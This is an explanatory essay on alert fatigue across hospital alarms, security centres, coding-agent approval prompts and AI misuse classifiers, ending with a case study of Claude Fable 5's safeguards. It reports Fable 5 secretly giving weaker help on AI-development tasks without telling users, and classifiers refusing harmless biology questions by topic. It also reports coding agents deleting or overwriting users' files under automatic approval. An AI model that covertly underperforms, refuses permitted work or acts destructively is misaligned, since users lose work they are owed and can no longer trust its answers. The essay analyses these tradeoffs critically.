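# Alert fatigue and the bypassing of AI safety controls

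## What alert fatigue and bypass are, and why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Alert fatigue is a decline in how well people respond to warnings after seeing many of them. Much of the research comes from hospitals, where software warns about drug doses and bedside monitors sound alarms. The same problem affects AI safety controls, such as the filters that block suspicious requests to a chatbot. It also affects the permission prompts from coding agents, which are AI programs that edit files and run commands on someone's computer. When these controls raise many false alarms, people stop reading the warnings, switch the controls off or find a way round them.

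HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) reports a drug error in July 2013 at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). A doctor ordered an antibiotic for a 16-year-old without noticing that the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram instead of milligrams, so the order was for 39 times the intended dose. Wachter, a physician at UCSF, writes in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that the doctor clicked out of an overdose alert and the pharmacist then clicked out of another alert. A nurse gave the boy all 39 pills, and hours later he had a grand mal seizure, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016). He survived. Wachter adds that UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the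 alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer funded by the US government.

An alert, in the broad sense, is any signal, prompt or block that a control uses to draw attention or stop an action. The doctor and the pharmacist each overrode an alert, which means going past it by a route the control offers, such as an "OK" button. Bypassing a control means disabling it or doing the work by a route it does not cover.

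A false positive is a harmless event that a safety control flags or blocks. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful event that the control lets through. Precision is the share of alerts triggered by harmful events, and the base rate is how common harmful events are among everything the control examines.

### The base-rate arithmetic

Suppose 10,000 requests reach an AI system and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector catches 90% of the harmful requests, which is 9, and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 100. The reviewer sees about 109 alerts, of which 9 are true, so precision is about 8%.

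The same detector would look excellent in a laboratory. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99% of its alerts would be true. The general formula appears in *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of phishing websites:

precision = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When harm is rare, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the catch rate. In the example, raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the share of harmless requests flagged from 1% to 0.1%, with the catch rate still at 90%, lifts precision to about 47%, because there are then 9 true alerts for every 10 false ones. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate has to fall to roughly the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*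 (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) reaches the same 47% for a defence against deepfake impersonation that lets 99.9% of innocent cases pass.

Real detectors can give results close to those in the worked example. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. On English text, the service flagged 88.6% of harmful messages and 1.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, if one message in a thousand were harmful, about 6% of flags would be correct. For social engineering (manipulating someone into giving up money or access), 95.7% of flags were correct on the balanced test set, but Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound on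 that share falls to 8.3% if one message in a hundred is harmful.

Those figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. A software company commissioned the study, all the messages were synthetic, and Tuzhykov designed most of the harmless ones to resemble harmful ones. The service flagged none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages, but 99 messages are far too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. At this base rate, precision would be 47% with the lower rate and 8% with the higher one. To find its own rate, an organisation would need to count false positives on thousands of its own harmless messages. Tuzhykov also advises platforms to measure on their own traffic.

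### Moving the threshold

Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% while still catching 90% of harmful requests takes a better detector. Most organisations can more easily adjust the threshold. A typical detector gives each request a score and flags those that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more harmful requests, and lowering it does the reverse. The middle row below shows the detector from the example, and the other two rows show invented but plausible settings of the same detector, all for 10,000 requests of which 10 are harmful.

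| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Misses | False positives | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 6 | 4 | about 10 (0.1%) | 38% |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | about 100 (1%) | 8% |
| Low | 10 | 0 | about 1,000 (10%) | 1% |

Moving from the middle setting to the low one catches one more harmful request but adds about 900 false alerts. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff for a real detector of malicious software packages. The detector caught 90% of malicious packages at a false-positive rate of 10%, and 96% at a rate of 30%.

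The right setting depends on the number of alerts as well as on precision. The same detector, at the 10% setting, ran for 37 days on the packages one company used. It raised 46 false alerts, and no attack on those packages took place in that time, so precision was zero. That was still little more than one alert a day, which a security engineer could check in minutes. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, the researchers chose a 0.1% setting, which produced about 2.5 true and 2.2 false alerts a day.

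The table also counts only what the detector catches. If a person has to act on each alert, the harm stopped is the number caught multiplied by the share of true alerts that the person handles properly. The low threshold catches 10 and the middle one 9, so the low threshold stops more harm only if the response rate at about 1,000 alerts is more than nine tenths of the rate at 109. The high threshold catches only 6, but it stops more harm than the middle one if the response rate at 109 alerts is less than two thirds of the rate at 16. Alert fatigue can therefore make a more sensitive detector less protective. How often this happens depends on how steeply response rates fall as alerts increase, which has to be measured.

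### A term that few studies define

PSNet describes alert fatigue as workers becoming desensitised to safety alerts and so ignoring them or failing to respond appropriately. This description gives no test for whether a particular ward or company has the problem. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, a 2026 review of systematic reviews by Ray, Wilson and colleagues, looked for such tests in 22 reviews. Only one had an operational definition, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. The others mostly counted alerts, overrides and acceptances. Only three of the 22 reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

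We should expect a careful person to override most alerts from an imprecise control. At 8% precision, a perfect reviewer overrides 92% of alerts. PSNet reports that clinicians override the vast majority of medication warnings, but this does not by itself show that anyone is fatigued.

Ray and colleagues give another reason for caution. If fatigue were the cause, people would override every type of alert at similar rates, because they would have stopped telling them apart. In one study they cite, clinicians made the most inappropriate overrides on drug-interaction alerts, though they did not override those alerts most often overall. These clinicians may have underrated the danger of drug interactions. If so, the remedy would be to show the severity more clearly, and removing alerts could cause clinicians to miss more dangers.

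Their own proposal is to look for a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences such as workload. They call this hypothetical, and nobody has yet validated it. It would also be hard to apply, because someone has to judge which responses were appropriate, and with 9 true alerts in 10,000 requests, a decline in appropriate responses to the true ones could take a long time to detect. But it separates fatigue from justified overriding, which a raw override count cannot do.

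Measuring alert fatigue only by behaviour misses how clinicians experience it. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some no longer noticed alerts, and some recognised the type of alert from its title and dismissed it unread ("you just click through them automatically"). Others read the alerts and found the effort wearing. Many of those who dismissed alerts on sight did not feel fatigued. Newton and colleagues conclude that fatigue is a matter of degree and that researchers should ask clinicians about it as well as watch what they click. Whether a control still protects anyone depends on how far appropriate responses have fallen, and the interviews are more useful for finding out why they fall.

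### Ignoring, disabling and routing around

People who are fed up with a noisy control can respond in one of three ways, which leave quite different amounts of protection.

People can ignore an alert, which in practice means overriding it without reading it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about approval prompts, where a coding agent asks a person to allow or reject one proposed action. About a fifth of those who answered the questions on permissions said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved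 at least one type of action without close review.

Ignoring prompts leaves the most protection in place, because the prompts still appear and people may still notice an unusual one. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, so their actual attention may well be lower.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can disable all permission prompts with a flag, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts disabled, and users approve 97% of the prompts they do see.

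People can also disable a control piecemeal through allow rules, which let a whole class of actions proceed without a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies the "always allow" button as the common remedy for fatigue with the worst long-term security, because each click expands what the agent may do unreviewed and none reduces it. For the allowed actions, only other protections remain, such as backups or a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach). The setting is recorded, however, so an administrator can find and reverse it.

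Routing around a control means leaving it on but doing the work somewhere it doesn't apply. An employee whose company chatbot refuses a legitimate request might paste it into a different chatbot at home. The control still works for whatever passes through it, but its performance is harder to judge from its records, because moving work elsewhere reduces the number of alerts, just as improving the control would.

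### Who bears the harm

Approval prompts mainly protect people from their own agent. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files. Among cases with actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting or other writes, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports, and uninformative prompts in 31. Because people chose to publish these complaints and security reports, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval goes wrong. Much of the damage was to the files of the person running the agent, so people who loosen the prompts to save time also take on much of the risk.

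A misuse classifier is a smaller automated system that protects other people from the user by deciding whether to block a request, such as one for help with a fraud or a weapon. Every false positive is a refusal for the user, while a miss harms someone else, such as the victim of a fraud. An approval prompt can sensibly offer a "proceed" button because the person clicking it usually wants the protection to work. The same button on a misuse classifier would let the people it is meant to stop override it.

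Many cases fall in between. The doctor who clicks past a dose alert wants the patient to be safe, but it is the patient who would have the seizure. A developer who switches off prompts on a work machine is taking risks with an employer's data, and perhaps its customers' data. In such cases, it helps to ask who would be harmed by a miss before asking who should be allowed to adjust the control.

People disagree about what to do with noisy controls, and there are four views in the debate. Some would cut the false alarms first because, in Wachter's words, "An unnecessary alert is dangerous." Others would tolerate false alarms wherever a single miss could be catastrophic, and accept the lost time in exchange for protection. Supporters of automated review would have a classifier handle routine approvals instead of people, because it does not tire. Still others would let operators, the people or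 organisations that deploy and configure an AI system, adjust the control themselves, arguing that operators know their own work and its risks better than the company that supplies the model.

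## The case for cutting false alarms first

Many alarm engineers, nurses and security analysts would cut false alarms before doing anything else, because each one takes up limited attention and gives people a reason to expect the next alarm to be false too. The case depends on how much false alarms slow people's responses to true ones, and on whether it is possible to remove false alarms without losing true ones. Most of the evidence on both points comes from hospital wards.

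### How many hospital alarms need a response

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a reading stays outside its limits for a few seconds, or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at UCSF in March 2013, four months before the antibiotic overdose at the university's children's hospital. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about 1,250 including silent on-screen messages. Nurse researchers then compared 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm with the recorded traces and judged 89% false.

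An accurate alarm can also be useless, because some abnormal readings need no treatment. Researchers therefore often count "actionable" alarms, meaning those that warrant attention or treatment. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, collected 24 observational studies, nearly all from single hospitals, and found that the actionable share varied widely by setting:

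| Setting | Actionable share of alarms |
| --- | --- |
| Adult intensive care | under 1% to 26% |
| Adult wards | 20% to 36% |
| Recovery unit, adults and children | 17% |
| Children's intensive care | 3% to 13% |
| Children's ward | 1% |

A more recent audit, *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*, counted 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days, or about 41 per occupied bed per hour (one every 88 seconds). Staff acted on 5% of the alarms.

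A figure like that 5% may understate how many alarms deserved action. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, classify an alarm as actionable if staff respond within a set time with a treatment, such as more oxygen or a changed drug dose. Under this rule, a true alarm that everyone ignored counts as nonactionable, so alarms will look worse in units where staff are more fatigued. Drew and colleagues avoided this problem by judging the heart traces instead of the staff's response, and still found that about nine in ten of the alarms they checked were false.

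A few patients can produce a large share of the alarms. One patient at UCSF, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal on most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45% of the heart-rhythm alarms that Drew and colleagues checked. Another had a persistent irregular heartbeat averaging 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the unit's upper limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, and for six days the monitor produced an average of 211 audible and silent alarms an hour.

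Nurses' accounts fit these numbers. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, surveyed 70 nurses at a Munich hospital. Two thirds said alarms were too frequent on their ward, and 63% said alarms often sounded when the patient was not in danger. Only 31% said the staff responsible reacted quickly and appropriately. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, interviewed 20 nurses and nurse managers in Beijing. One manager admitted to sometimes not paying much attention because "adverse events of alarms seem to be rare". That is a reasonable view of the base rate, but acting on it can leave a true alarm unanswered.

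### Deaths and slow responses

The best-known evidence of harm is *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), also known as Sentinel Event Alert 50, from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. It lists 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. It also cites 566 alarm-related deaths in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration between January 2005 and June 2010. In one case from 2010, alarms sounded when a 60-year-old man in intensive care with a head injury had a racing heart and falling oxygen. Staff responded only after an hour, when a further alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He suffered irreversible brain damage and died days later.

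These counts show that alarm failures kill people, but they are weaker evidence that too many alarms are the cause. The Joint Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor without giving a number for it. It did count some other factors, which could overlap. In 36 events, someone had inappropriately turned alarm signals off, as we would expect if noise drives people to disable alarms. But in 30 events the alarm system was absent or inadequate, and in 25 the alarm was not audible everywhere it needed to be, so those hospitals needed more or louder alarms. Reporting was also voluntary, and the Joint Commission warns against using the data to infer how often such events happen.

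If noise slows people down, nurses with more alarms should respond later. Paine and colleagues found only two studies that tested this. On an adult ward, nurses took 58 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to reach those with the fewest, but the number of false alarms made no detectable difference. In a children's hospital, nurses responded more slowly the more nonactionable alarms they had heard in the previous two hours. The second result supports the argument better. But both studies were observational, and nurses whose patients set off more alarms may respond later because they are busier. The delay on the adult ward was also only seconds, and neither study shows that such delays lead to alarms going unanswered for an hour.

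It may be possible to speed up responses without removing many alarms. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) tested a laminated checklist placed under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days. Response times fell by 15% to 23%, while repeated alarms fell by only 8% to 10%. I would not put much weight on this result.

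Only one unit received the checklist. Several of the comparison units' figures were identical to the decimal in two 24-hour observations, which is hard to explain.

### Making monitors quieter

The simplest way to cut alarms is to widen the limits. Clemenson and Tellson (2023) widened the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15% on an American children's unit, and nonactionable alarms fell by up to 43%. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reports this result in a review of nine studies. A 15% change would raise an upper heart-rate limit of 130 to about 150, the limit Drew and colleagues suggested for the UCSF patient with the irregular heartbeat.

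A hospital can also add a short delay, so that the monitor sounds only if the reading stays out of range. Many out-of-range readings recover within seconds, and the cause is often a patient moving or a sensor slipping. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but it would also have delayed the alarm for every real drop in oxygen by 30 seconds.

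Nurses can set alarm limits for each patient, which helps most with the few patients who produce a large share of the alarms. Software can remind nurses to do this. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, the monitor suggested new limits when a nurse silenced an alarm that staff had already silenced several times, or that had been active for more than a fifth of the last half hour. The software excluded the highest-priority alarms. The number of alarms fell, and fewer nurses reported encountering cases where someone had ignored an important alarm.

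A third of the heart-rhythm alarms that Drew and colleagues checked were for a rhythm that, according to guidelines, needs no treatment in hospital even when the alarm is correct. The manufacturer's default for this rhythm was a silent message, but UCSF had changed it to an audible warning. Restoring the default would silence thousands of alarms that nurses would not act on.

Results vary considerably between projects. A children's unit described in *Utilizing Data and Alarm Champions to Enhance Alarm Management* (2024) fitted alarm settings to each patient and cut alarms from 178 to 97 per bed per day, but this took ten years. In one of the studies that Ferreira and colleagues reviewed, total alarms rose after nurses began setting limits for each patient. They also cite a meta-analysis that found such projects had only a small overall effect on alarm numbers. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings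 and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that another intensive care unit switched off nine types of alarm, added a 10-second delay to oxygen alarms and trained the nurses, but that these changes were not enough to improve alarm fatigue.

Klopfenstein and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether removing nonactionable alarms reduces fatigue or improves responses, so even a large fall in alarms would not show that either had happened.

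### What quieter monitors miss

The main objection is that wider limits, like any higher threshold, may also remove alarms that staff need, as the editorial *Pushing limits* points out.

The clearest evidence for the objection comes from a randomised trial in a recovery unit, which Paine and colleagues describe. Lowering the oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. The likely reason is that an alarm at 90% prompts a nurse to act before oxygen falls further. Such an alarm may therefore prevent harm even if it looks false because the patient is not yet in danger. The researchers also calculated that a 15-second delay would have cut alarms by a similar amount, but it would have delayed warnings of sudden, severe drops.

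Other studies in the same review are more encouraging. One hospital monitored every patient on a ward, using wide alarm limits and a delay before alarms sounded, and had only four alarms per patient per day. Emergency rescues and transfers to intensive care both fell. This is the best result for the view that quiet monitors are safer, although monitoring more patients may explain the improvement. A children's ward that combined several changes reported no missed emergencies, and a heart unit cut alarms without more adverse events. These were before-and-after comparisons, and emergencies on a single ward are rare enough that a small increase could easily go unnoticed.

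Goel, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Analysis of Proposed Data-Driven Physiologic Alarm Parameters for Hospitalized Children*, tested new alarm limits on old records before any monitor used them. From the charts of 7,202 children on ordinary wards, they calculated the range that covered the middle 90% of heart rates and breathing rates at each age. In a second group of 2,287 children, 56% fewer readings fell outside these limits than outside the hospital's existing ones. They then checked both sets of limits against 148 past emergencies. In the 12 hours beforehand, the old limits would have flagged the child in 144 cases and the new limits in 138. The new limits missed eight children whom the old ones flagged and picked up two whom the old ones missed. In all eight missed cases, other signs, such as low oxygen or vomiting blood, had alerted staff.

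This looks like a good trade. The new limits flag about 4% fewer of the emergencies, so they protect more children if staff become even 5% more likely to respond properly to a flag, though nobody measured whether staff did. The old limits' score of 144 also makes them look better than they are. An earlier study found that 54% of readings from children in hospital were outside the accepted ranges, and limits that tight will flag nearly every child who later deteriorates, along with a great many who don't.

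Goel and colleagues' results don't show how much quieter a real ward would become, because they used readings from patients' charts, and monitors also sound for loose sensors, movement and low oxygen. *Inpatient-Derived Vital Sign Parameters Implementation* (2017) reports that alarms fell by 21% when a 20-bed ward, mostly for children with heart conditions, adopted limits of this kind. The team also tracked missed emergencies, which is unusual. Ferreira and colleagues found that the studies in their review rarely measured what happened to patients. They list the 43% cut as made without compromising safety, but they caution against treating any fall in alarms as proof that patients are safer.

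### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Software on laptops, servers and network links records what happens, and detection rules pick out suspicious patterns, such as a login from an unusual country or a file that resembles known malware. Each match produces an alert with a severity rating. A junior analyst checks details such as who owns the machine and what else it did that day, then closes the alert or passes it to a senior colleague. People have traditionally done this first sorting, but software now does some of it.

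For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in these centres and interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools produced very high rates of false positives, but attributed most of them to "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly detects the behaviour it describes, but the behaviour is legitimate. For example, an administrator running a remote script can look exactly like an intruder doing the same thing. A more accurate detector of remote scripts would not help. The analyst needs inside knowledge of which administrators run which scripts, and this differs between organisations, much as the right heart-rate limit differs between patients.

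In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one centre received over four years, about 79,000 a day. The centre knew of 11 successful attacks in that period. One attack can set off many alerts, so these figures don't directly give the share of alerts that came from successful attacks, but no team could read 79,000 alerts a day. In practice, analysts have to filter them, either by deliberate rules or by happening to skip some.

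The 2013 breach at Target, an American retail chain, is the standard example of true alerts that led to no action. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (2014), Target had recently installed a malware detection system made by FireEye. On 30 November 2013, the system raised an alert about the attackers' software. A monitoring team in Bangalore noticed the alert and told the security centre in Minneapolis, which did not act. More alerts followed on 2 December. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off. Target began investigating only after the US Department of Justice contacted it in mid-December, by which time the thieves had 40 million card numbers.

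Supporters of cutting false alarms cite the Target breach as a case where frequent false alarms led staff to dismiss a real one. That may be what happened, but the public account doesn't settle it. Analysts in Bangalore noticed the alert and escalated it, and Target later said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. The team may have become used to false alerts, or it may have made an ordinary mistake about this one. Either way, the case shows that a working detector offers no protection if staff decide not to act on its alerts.

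### Alarm budgets and the removal of bad checks

Engineers in oil refineries and power stations responded to the same problem by setting limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. A 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, did much to prompt these limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

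EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, says that an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable in normal running. After something goes wrong, it suggests no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes. The American standard ISA-18.2 uses similar figures, with about 150 alarms a day likely to be acceptable and about 300 the most an operator can manage. These targets come mainly from experience in control rooms, so they are better read as rules of thumb than as measured limits of attention. Hospital monitors still far exceed them. A UCSF intensive care nurse with a single bed would have had more than 150 audible alarms a day, and the audit that found 41 alarms per bed per hour put the rate at nearly seven times the acceptable level.

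A plant might be tempted to meet an alarm budget by raising thresholds, which risks missing real faults just as widening the limits on a monitor does. ISA-18.2 guards against this by defining an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. For each alarm, engineers record the cause, the consequence of ignoring it and what the operator should do. If there is nothing to do, the signal should not be an alarm. Removing such alarms reduces noise without making the plant less likely to catch a real fault, and silencing the alarm for the untreatable heart rhythm at UCSF would have a similar effect.

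Google limits false alarms from the software that checks its programmers' code for mistakes. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning after which the developer takes no positive action, so a correct warning that developers ignore counts as false. For checks that appear during code review, fewer than 10% of warnings may be effective false positives. Developers can click "Not useful" on any warning, and if the rate of those clicks exceeds 10% for a check, the team switches it off until its author improves it.

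Google's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever writes the check, and it gives developers good reason to read the warnings that remain. It suits Google because the developers who judge the warnings want working code, and because tests and human reviewers can still catch bugs. The rule would be dangerous where harm is rare and severe. Of the six heart-rhythm alarms that Drew and colleagues checked, the most accurate was for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes without treatment. Yet 32% of those alarms were false, so under Google's rule a hospital would have to switch that alarm off.

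## The case for accepting false alarms where a miss could be catastrophic

Hospitals put up with false alarms for ventricular fibrillation because missing a real case can kill the patient. Some AI developers defend their strictest controls the same way. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they would rather refuse many students and doctors than help that one person.

In one respect, the argument for accepting false alarms is stronger for an AI misuse classifier than for a hospital alarm. False alarms may make nurses slower to respond to real ones, but a misuse classifier blocks requests automatically, so its false positives annoy users without weakening its response to the next harmful request.

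### Weighing a miss against a refusal

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm that answering it would do in that case, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate request. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

When harm is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the rule is roughly to block when p exceeds C ÷ H.

Suppose a refusal costs a legitimate user $10 worth of time. If the danger is a fraud that costs its victim $1,000, it makes sense to block requests with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. Now suppose the danger is a biological weapon, and that answering a harmful request adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an outbreak costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from answering a harmful request is then $100 million, and the threshold drops to one in ten million. A classifier could refuse ten million legitimate users for every harmful request it stopped and still break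 even, with a precision of 0.00001%.

I invented these numbers, and the result depends heavily on them. If the chance of an outbreak were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the threshold would rise from one in ten million to one in 100,000. Nobody has good estimates of these chances, so a developer could use the rule to defend almost any threshold.

The rule has limits whatever numbers are used. H is the harm done by answering a particular request. A school question about natural selection in giraffes has an H of practically zero, even if a terrorist asks it, so the harm a pandemic would do can't justify blocking it. H is also small if the person could easily get the same help elsewhere. The rule applies to each request separately, so a classifier that does far more good than harm overall may still block many requests it should let through.

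### The safety margin and the fallback

Anthropic relied on this argument when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The company therefore blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing that most of the people affected would be legitimate users.

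Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the general method, using cybersecurity as the example. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and requests that could serve either attack or defence. They also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. A classifier makes most of its mistakes near its boundary, so moving the boundary well away from the harmful requests means more mistakes fall on harmless ones. Someone who gets slightly past the boundary is likely to reach only material from the margin. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model so that it could release the model's other capabilities widely.

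The cybersecurity check has two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later version, Fable 5.1. A small detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and picks out conversations related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.

When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's apps pass it to a less capable model and tell the user. This fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and by August it was Opus 5 for biology. According to Anthropic's help pages, a conversation in the chat app then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so a single false positive can affect every later request in the conversation. Developers who use the programming interface (API) get a refusal unless they turn the fallback on, according to the article *Claude Fable 5's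 Benchmark Problems*.

A fallback makes a wide margin easier to justify because it lowers C. If a weaker answer costs the user $1 where a refusal would have cost $10, the threshold in the example falls tenfold. The article reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 93% with the fallback on and at 56% when it counted every refusal as a failure. On these exam questions, the fallback recovered most of the score lost to refusals.

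Diverting responses to another model may recover less on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The two groups had different tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

### How often Fable 5 fell back at launch

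Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 would fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. Both can be true because most sessions involve neither subject. A session with ten fallbacks also counts only once. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a biology student would have experienced.

Outside testers found much higher rates on some kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects three of their results, and *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an unnamed author, provides a fourth.

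| Tester | Material | Share diverted or refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Sessions of early users | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index of AI ability | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Unnamed author | 120 multiple-choice exam questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The unnamed author took 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. Fable 5's classifier blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked 11 in virology, 9 in chemistry and 8 in medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall block rate of 36% depends on the author's choice of subjects, half of which were close to biology or chemistry. With only 15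 questions per subject, the higher rate for school biology than for virology could be due to chance. But the test does show that the classifier blocked questions by topic, largely regardless of whether the answers could help anyone do harm.

### Hidden safeguards and visible ones

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The figure of 5% of sessions refers to the visible fallbacks.

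AI researchers objected within hours, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, as they do in biology and cybersecurity.

The company's explanation describes a real tradeoff between making safeguards visible and limiting false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". People who see every block can learn where the boundary lies, so the provider needs a wide margin around the requests it most wants to stop. If the safeguard is hidden, they can't learn the boundary this way, so the provider can target it narrowly and produce very few false positives. *Claude Fable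 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) also quotes Anthropic's warning that visibility would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

But a hidden false positive does more harm than a visible one. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the request, complain or use another tool, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days building on it. Outsiders also can't check a claim of "very few false positives" if the people affected don't know about them. The 0.03% figure is a share of all traffic and includes requests that Anthropic meant to catch, so it doesn't show how many of the affected requests were false positives.

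Everyone else is also worse off, since any user who gets a poor answer now has reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* welcomed the quick change but added that it did not fully repair the broken trust. On balance, I think the reversal was right, even though it means more false positives, because people can report the visible ones and Anthropic can then correct them.

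### Narrowing the margin

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls and brought it back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. The company acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

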